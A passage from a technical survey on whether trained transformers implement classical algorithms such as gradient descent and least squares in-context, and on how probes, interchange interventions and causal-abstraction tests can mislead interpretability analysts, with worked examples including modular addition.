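Linear attention computes the same thing if its key and query matrices select the inputs, its value matrix selects the answers, and its output matrix multiplies the result by η/N.

Suppose the prompt contains two examples, (1, 0) with answer 2 and (1, 1) with answer 3, which fit the rule 2x₁ + x₂. The query is (0, 1), so the right answer is 1. With η/N = 0.5, the gradient step gives weights 0.5 × [2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1)] = (2.5, 1.5) and a prediction of 1.5. Attention gives the same prediction, 0.5 × (2 × 0 + 3 × 1) = 1.5.

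The layer also subtracts the new model's predictions from the answers in the prompt, leaving −0.5 and −1, so that later layers can take more steps. The next layer uses these remainders as the answers and adds 0.5 × (−0.5 × 0 − 1 × 1) = −0.5, which brings the prediction to 1.

Transformers can also be constructed to carry out methods other than gradient descent, so the existence proofs give no reason to prefer gradient descent over those methods. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, use several full transformer layers to take a gradient step on one example, and also construct an update for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, construct transformers that approximate ridge regression and least squares. *Transformers with Signatures*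 (2026) gives layers that approximate steps for the Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero.

### Do trained layers match the construction?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems with ten-dimensional inputs and ten examples each. They compared the trained layer with their construction, set to its best step size. The derivative of a linear model's prediction with respect to the new input gives the regression weights the model has inferred from the prompt. During training, the cosine similarity between the two models' derivatives rose to almost 1, and their errors became identical.

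Two different algorithms could produce the same predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues also looked at the weights. After a rescaling that doesn't affect the output, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a model with the same error. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and gradient descent lost accuracy together. These results are very good evidence that the layer takes a gradient step. Layers trained repeatedly on only 128 problems didn't align with the construction, so the match depended on varied training data.

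Deeper linear models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and resembled gradient descent less closely. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant called GD++ fits these models much better. At each step, GD++ also replaces every input xⱼ with xⱼ − γXXᵀxⱼ, where X is the matrix whose columns are the inputs in the prompt. This change wouldn't help a single-layer model, because only later layers would use the new inputs.

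Choosing an algorithm after the original one has failed carries some risk, because a flexible enough variant will fit anything. But GD++ has only ten adjustable numbers for a five-layer model with more than 2,000 weights, and the cosine similarity was again close to 1. When a model applied the same layer repeatedly, its weights contained the extra term where the construction puts it. The evidence is weaker for models whose layers differ. Averaging their weights with the constructed ones raised the error, and the match got worse far outside the training range.

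Softmax attention matches gradient descent less closely than linear attention does. One softmax head couldn't match the error of a gradient step, but two heads came much closer. For small scores z, exp(z) is roughly 1 + z, so subtracting one head from another removes the constant and leaves something like linear attention. The trained weights showed this cancellation, but the layer was still less similar to gradient descent than the linear layer was. Layer normalisation also reduced the similarity.

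Ordinary text also doesn't put each input and its answer in one token. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer model seemed to use its first layer to copy each answer next to its input. Its error matched that of one gradient step rather than two.

### When training provably finds the construction

The close match for a single linear layer is partly a consequence of how little such a layer can do. Apart from terms that don't help, its prediction has the form

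(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢᵀAx)

where A is a matrix formed from its weights. If A is a multiple of the identity, this is a plain gradient step. Otherwise it is a preconditioned gradient step, which uses different step sizes in different directions. Training can therefore only choose A.

In 2023, Ahn and colleagues and, separately, Mahankali and colleagues proved which single gradient step gives the lowest average error on random linear regression problems. It is a plain step if the inputs vary equally in all directions and a preconditioned step otherwise. For normally distributed inputs with covariance Λ, and true regression weights that vary equally in all directions, the best preconditioning matrix A is the inverse of (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N)I, where N is the number of examples in the prompt and tr Λ is the sum of the input variances.

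Whether training reaches the best weights is a separate question from what those weights are. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2024) proves that it does for one linear attention layer, given a suitable random start, infinitely small training steps, and an average over all possible prompts. For this layer and this kind of data, the construction therefore predicts the result of training. The proofs don't cover softmax attention, feedforward networks or text.

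The formula also shows how the trained layer fails when the distribution of inputs changes. For long prompts, A is close to the inverse of the covariance of the training inputs, and it stays fixed after training. Suppose the training inputs are single numbers with variance 1, so A is about 1. If the inputs in new prompts are twice as large, the average of xᵢ² is 4, and the layer's predictions are about four times too large. Least squares would still give the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that larger, nonlinear transformers handle such changes better, especially if the training prompts vary in the same way.

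### Gradient descent or something faster?

Gradient descent is slow when the inputs in a prompt vary much more in some directions than in others. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs, measures this imbalance. With a ratio of 80 and the best step size, each step leaves 79/81 of the error in the slowest direction, so about 82% of that error remains after eight steps.

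Newton's method, the standard second-order method, avoids the problem by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of XXᵀ, which solves a linear regression in one step. GD++ moves slightly towards this method. Von Oswald and colleagues note that its change to the inputs resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse. The change turns each eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ into λ(1 − γλ)². With 25 examples per prompt, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, and the trained models used γ = 0.099. By this formula, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest falls from about 80 to 16.

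Akyürek and colleagues found signs of faster methods in standard transformers trained on regression problems. A one-layer model was closest to a single gradient step, but the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Their best models matched least squares for almost any number of examples, including prompts with about as many examples as input dimensions. The eigenvalue ratio is usually very large for those prompts, so one plain gradient step per layer can't explain the match.

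When the answers in the prompt contained noise, the models' predictions matched those of ridge regression with the penalty that minimises the expected error. This shows that the models predict almost as well as possible on their training distribution, but it doesn't show how. Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on the activations and decoded the regression weights and the sums Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ from late layers. Gradient descent and ridge regression both use these quantities, so finding them doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

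Small models can also learn a direct formula. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares answer without iterating. Linear attention can only multiply and add, but the formula requires division, which layer normalisation can supply. In some cases, transformers trained with a penalty that favours sparse weights mainly used this mechanism. They also had another mechanism, which the paper doesn't identify, that improved the fit.

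### Unfamiliar regression problems

An algorithm such as least squares works on any regression problem, so testing a model on unfamiliar problems can show whether it uses that algorithm. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) found in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* that a trained transformer's error falls with more examples about as fast as that of least squares. With 20 input dimensions and 20 examples, the transformer's error was 0.02, while the error of least squares was zero.

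Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, used the same kind of problem but trained transformers only on inputs from a ten-dimensional subspace of the 20 dimensions. The models failed on prompts with inputs from the other dimensions, although this change does not affect least squares. Results were similar when the true regression weights, rather than the inputs, were restricted to a subspace during training. Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these models generalise.

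The conclusion holds for least squares and plain gradient descent but is too strong for preconditioned gradient descent. If the training inputs all lie in a subspace, training never adjusts the entries of A that act on directions outside it. A layer in which those entries stayed near zero would ignore those directions, even though it took a preconditioned gradient step on every prompt.

Changing the answers instead of the inputs is a stricter test. If every answer in a prompt doubles, the predictions of gradient descent from zero, preconditioned gradient descent, GD++, Newton's method and least squares also double, so their relative error stays the same. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer did much worse than gradient descent when the distribution of the answers changed, although the inputs had the same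 eigenvalues as in training. This is evidence that none of these methods describes the model exactly.

Standard transformers also stop improving long before an exact algorithm would. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the transformers' mean squared error levels off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent. The models even struggled to learn precise multiplication. They may therefore approximate a classical method over the range of problems they were trained on.

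Hill and colleagues found that activations for familiar prompts tended to share the same two leading directions, while those for unfamiliar prompts didn't. A score based on this pattern correlated closely with low error, so an analyst could treat a low score as a warning sign without knowing which algorithm the model runs.

### Pretrained language models

Researchers trained all these regression models on the kind of problem they later tested them on. Language models learn to predict text, and their ability to learn from prompts is a by-product. Dai and colleagues tested GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six classification tasks. They compared giving a model up to 32 examples in its prompt with fine-tuning its key and value matrices on the same examples.

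In-context learning correctly classified more than 85% of the test items that fine-tuning had corrected, but it was also much more accurate than fine-tuning overall. On film reviews, the smaller model classified 92.7% of all items correctly from its prompt, so its 91.8% accuracy on the corrected items doesn't suggest any special connection between the two methods.

Dai and colleagues also measured whether the prompt and fine-tuning change the attention output in the same direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with about zero for random vectors. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length one before subtracting the original output, so two unrelated random changes can have a similarity of 0.25 if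 they are large enough. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

Deutch and colleagues then ran the comparison on a model with random weights, which can't learn from its prompt. The table shows similarities between the changes caused by the prompt and those caused by fine-tuning.

| Task | Attention output: trained | Attention output: untrained | Attention scores: trained | Attention scores: untrained |
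|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Film reviews, five ratings (SST5) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Inference between sentences (CB) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The trained model scored clearly higher for attention outputs on only one task, so this measure doesn't support the idea that training taught the model to imitate gradient descent. The attention scores are more compatible with that idea, since the trained model did better on three tasks.

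Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning updates an early layer using gradients from later layers, whereas an early layer processing a prompt has no access to later ones. They designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer uses only its own output. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores, but both are still low.

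Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. Methods that process examples one at a time depend on order, but much less than the model did. The model is therefore unlikely to implement any of these methods exactly.

They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples and compared the ten most likely next words. In-context learning and fine-tuning shared fewer of these words than two in-context runs with the examples in different orders did. This is weaker evidence, because fine-tuned versions with different settings also had little in common with each other. The two methods differ more clearly in how many examples they need. On news topics, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512, and the latter was comparable to in-context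 learning with far fewer examples.

These experiments mainly count against Dai and colleagues' claim, which is about fine-tuning the language model itself. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, gradient descent trains a much smaller model, whose predictions exist only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to cover this case by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, and again found a clear gap. But they could not search every possible part of the network, so it may still contain a smaller model of this kind.

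Prompts for language models also differ from regression problems in what the examples have to supply. Suppose a prompt translates "dog" as "chien" and "cat" as "chat", then gives "owl". A small model trained from scratch on the first two pairs could not produce "hibou". A language model that does so must have learned the word during training, and the examples only have to show that the task is translation into French. Shen and colleagues suggest that language models may use examples this way, to identify a task they can already do.

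## Does passing the tests show that the model runs the algorithm?

A trained model can pass the tests for an algorithm without running it. A probe can compute a quantity that the model doesn't, and an intervention can change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Researchers have developed controls for both problems, and have also proved that a standard intervention test is almost meaningless if analysts may match the algorithm to the network in any way.

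### What a probe can learn by itself

Suppose a model's activations at each position identify only the word there. A flexible probe could still learn from its own training data that "cat" is a noun, which would make the model seem to represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, and train a second probe to predict these tags. The model's training did not depend on the tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

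The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises random tags almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

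This control has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag, so the control task relies much more on pure memorisation than the real one does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe.

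Newer studies use controls that test for a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success from a model's activations. Because success is more common at some positions in the text, a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they weren't relying on position alone.

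*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control that shuffles labels between whole sequences. For transformers that track permutations of three objects, the real probe was 93.8% accurate, while the controls stayed near the 17.7% achievable from position alone. But this control can't detect a probe that does the tracking itself. If the activations record every step of the sequence, a powerful enough probe could work out the final order from them, and it would still fail on shuffled labels because those labels don't depend on the steps.

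An untrained network is a better control for that, since it passes on information about its input without having learned the task. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks to predict sequences from random processes with known rules. An ideal predictor would keep a list of numbers summarising what the sequence so far implies about the future. Riechers and colleagues fitted a linear map plus a constant from the activations to those numbers. The fit was worse for untrained networks, and for trained networks when the numbers came instead from a predictor that uses only the last few tokens.

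### Swapping values between two runs

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the model uses a quantity, so an analyst also needs interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a general theory of network analysis based on interventions. The analyst treats the network and the algorithm as two causal systems and checks whether interventions have matching effects in both.

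The usual test is the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies to neural networks. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. In the algorithm, the analyst replaces an intermediate value in the base run with the same value from the source run, then finishes the calculation. In the network, the analyst does the same with the activations that supposedly hold that value. In the version most experiments use, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its output matches the network's for every swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

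Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first. To test it, the activations thought to hold x + y in a run on the base input, (1, 3, 5), are replaced with those from a run on the source input, (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 14, the sum of the source's x + y (9) and the base's z (5). The correct answers without a swap are 9 for the base and 15 for the source, so an output of 14 would be good evidence that the swapped activations hold x + y.

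| Value that the network computes first | Output with base (1, 3, 5) | Output with base (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 14 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 13 | 12 |

The second base can't distinguish the hypotheses. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping in any two of them adds 6 to the total. An analyst who tested only such pairs could get perfect accuracy for all three hypotheses.

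In a trained network, the value is unlikely to sit in a few neurons of its own. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a set of directions in the activations. If h(b) and h(s) are the activations for the base and the source, and R is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one, the swap replaces h(b) with

h(b) + Rᵀ(R h(s) − R h(b))

Each swap changes the activations only along the chosen directions. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. This search is a form of training, so like a probe, it can succeed for the wrong reasons.

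Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this search on GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without errors. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted all inputs, but x + y fitted better than the others, probably because x is available when the model processes y and z is not.

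The hypothesis that a layer holds the total x + y + z was perfectly accurate at every layer, even before the model had added anything. If the hypothesis is right, swapping in the total from the source input should make the model give the source's answer, but swapping in any activations that carry all the relevant information has the same effect. The perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that the layer holds the total. A high score means little unless the hypothesis predicts an output that differs from both the base's answer and the source's.

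### Many explanations can pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such criteria ever identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively.

They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then interpreted the units in each part as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part, or 45,543 altogether. They also started from two formulas for XOR and looked for units that matched the formulas' intermediate values. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

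As the width of the hidden layers rose from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 parts of its last few layers that could each do those layers' job.

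These counts overstate the problem in some ways. XOR has only four different inputs (apart from the small amount of noise added in training), so few inputs could distinguish two formulas. The same formula in two places is also counted as two incompatible explanations, although a network may do the same calculation twice. But the ambiguity between the two XOR formulas that both passed is real, and choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve it in these experiments.

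### Any algorithm fits if the matching is flexible enough

Distributed alignment search looks for directions, so it assumes that the network stores values linearly. Some networks may not, which is a reason to allow nonlinear maps too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

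A model can pass the tests without running the algorithm because the map can do the algorithm's computation instead. Each input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input from them, calculate the algorithm's intermediate value, and store it in a separate coordinate. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, so the map can translate that combination back into any activations that give the required output.

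Experiments showed that gradient descent can find such maps. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items and should answer "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. With nonlinear maps, an algorithm that checks both pairs reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. In another task, a language model reads a text about Juana and Kristi that ends "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had been trained.

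One reply is to restrict the maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that even a very complicated map can let an analyst control the network's output. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to do that. They add that the complicated maps proved strikingly hard to learn, although in the experiments this held for only one of three algorithms for the matching task.

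Testing on new inputs exposes some of these maps, but the inputs have to differ in kind from the training texts. Accuracy on the "gave it to" task was low when the test texts contained names that hadn't appeared in training. The 100% score also came from texts that weren't used to train the map, but the names in them had appeared in training.

### Linear maps can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting the maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem. They searched the language model Pythia-1B for a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman are"). Using a slightly more flexible version of the usual linear search, they found directions where swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb as the rule predicts.

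An activation with two numbers is enough to show how this can happen. The first number is 2 for a feminine subject and −2 for a masculine one, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second makes the verb plural if it is positive. Two sentences with singular subjects, one masculine and one feminine, then have activations (−2, −1) and (2, −1), which differ by (4, 0). If the analyst replaces only the masculine sentence's component along (1, 1) with the feminine sentence's, the masculine activation changes by (2, 2) and becomes (0, 1). The verb is now plural, but only because the swap carried information from the first number to the second, which the network itself never does.

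The same thing can happen with a more plausible hypothesis than this gender rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of such sums right, and the flexible linear search found two dimensions that seemed to hold the carried one. Replacing their values with those from a sum with no carry could change the model's answer from 91 to 81. But deleting those two dimensions left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions. The model therefore hardly needs them for addition, unless other parts of the network compensate for the loss.

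The geometry supported the same conclusion. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, the two directions could be aligned. An analyst can make both checks after a successful search. A deliberately false rule is also a useful control, much like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. If the search can make the model appear to follow the false rule, success with the real hypothesis is weaker evidence.

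### Two algorithms for modular addition, or one?

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Modulo 59, for example, 40 + 30 is 11. Small networks can learn this task, and researchers have studied their solutions closely. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer and described what is now called the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues then found a different algorithm in similar networks (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023).

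Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. For each of several frequencies f, the network represents a as (cos ka, sin ka) and b as (cos kb, sin kb), where k = 2πf/59. Lin recovered these waves from kernel eigenvectors.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles using identities such as

cos k(a + b) = cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb

This requires the network to multiply numbers that come from a by numbers that come from b. The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

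cos(k(a − b)/2) · (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2))

The next layer doubles the angle, which takes only absolute values, and ReLUs can compute those easily. Each candidate answer c then gets a score, summed over the frequencies. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the formulas:

- Clock: cos k(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos k(a + b − c)

Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the pizza score also depends on a − b. If a − b is 29, the extra factor is 0.03 at frequency 1, so that frequency contributes almost nothing. At frequency 2 the factor is 0.999. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies to handle all pairs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the dependence on a − b as one of two measures that Zhong and colleagues used to tell the algorithms apart. A probe for the waves in a and b would succeed on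 both kinds of network.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number from 0 to 14 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but waves can serve as approximate remainders. A wave with frequency 15 peaks about every 3.9 numbers (59/15), so a neuron that responds strongly to a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. Waves with other frequencies have differently spaced peaks, and only the correct answer is close to a peak of every wave. The paper found this pattern in both a clock network and a pizza network.

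| Description | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Adds modulo 59 | Yes | Yes |
| Combines approximate remainders | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplies numbers from a by numbers from b | Yes | No |
| Score depends on a − b | No | Yes |

Whether two networks run the same algorithm thus depends on how much detail the description includes. Zhong and colleagues checked the output of the pizza network's layer for every input and confirmed that the layer doubles the angle, but this check doesn't explain how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* gives a more detailed description, in which the layer performs numerical integration.

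The right level of description depends on what the analyst wants to predict. The approximate remainders are enough to explain why a network needs more than one frequency, but predicting which pairs of numbers get a low score at a given frequency requires knowing whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. A test supports a description only down to the level of the intermediate values it checked.

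### What an analyst may do after a pass

If a model passes the test, an analyst can use the classical tool on that model for the kind of input tested, and expect the accuracy the test measured. For example, an analyst might find directions that seem to hold the regression weights a transformer has inferred from its prompt. The analyst swaps the values along those directions between new prompts of the same kind, and the outputs match the regression formula within a chosen tolerance 95% of the time. The analyst can then read the weights for such a prompt and use the formula to predict how the model would answer other queries, expecting about one prediction in twenty to fall outside that tolerance. The analyst would need to test again for prompts with much larger inputs, or after further fine-tuning.

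The 95% also needs a baseline. On a yes/no task, guessing gives about 50%, and the same search on an untrained network may give far more than that.

An average can also hide that the algorithm describes the model well on some inputs and badly on others. Pîslar and colleagues therefore allow different explanations for different inputs. When GPT-2 adds three numbers, one group of inputs might fit the hypothesis that it adds x and y first, while another fits a different order. Inputs that fit no partial sum get the empty hypothesis, which concerns only the total. The analyst sets the required accuracy and measures how many inputs have an explanation other than the empty one. On this task and one with logical formulas, combining hypotheses explained more inputs than any single hypothesis at every level of accuracy. Stricter requirements still left more inputs unexplained.
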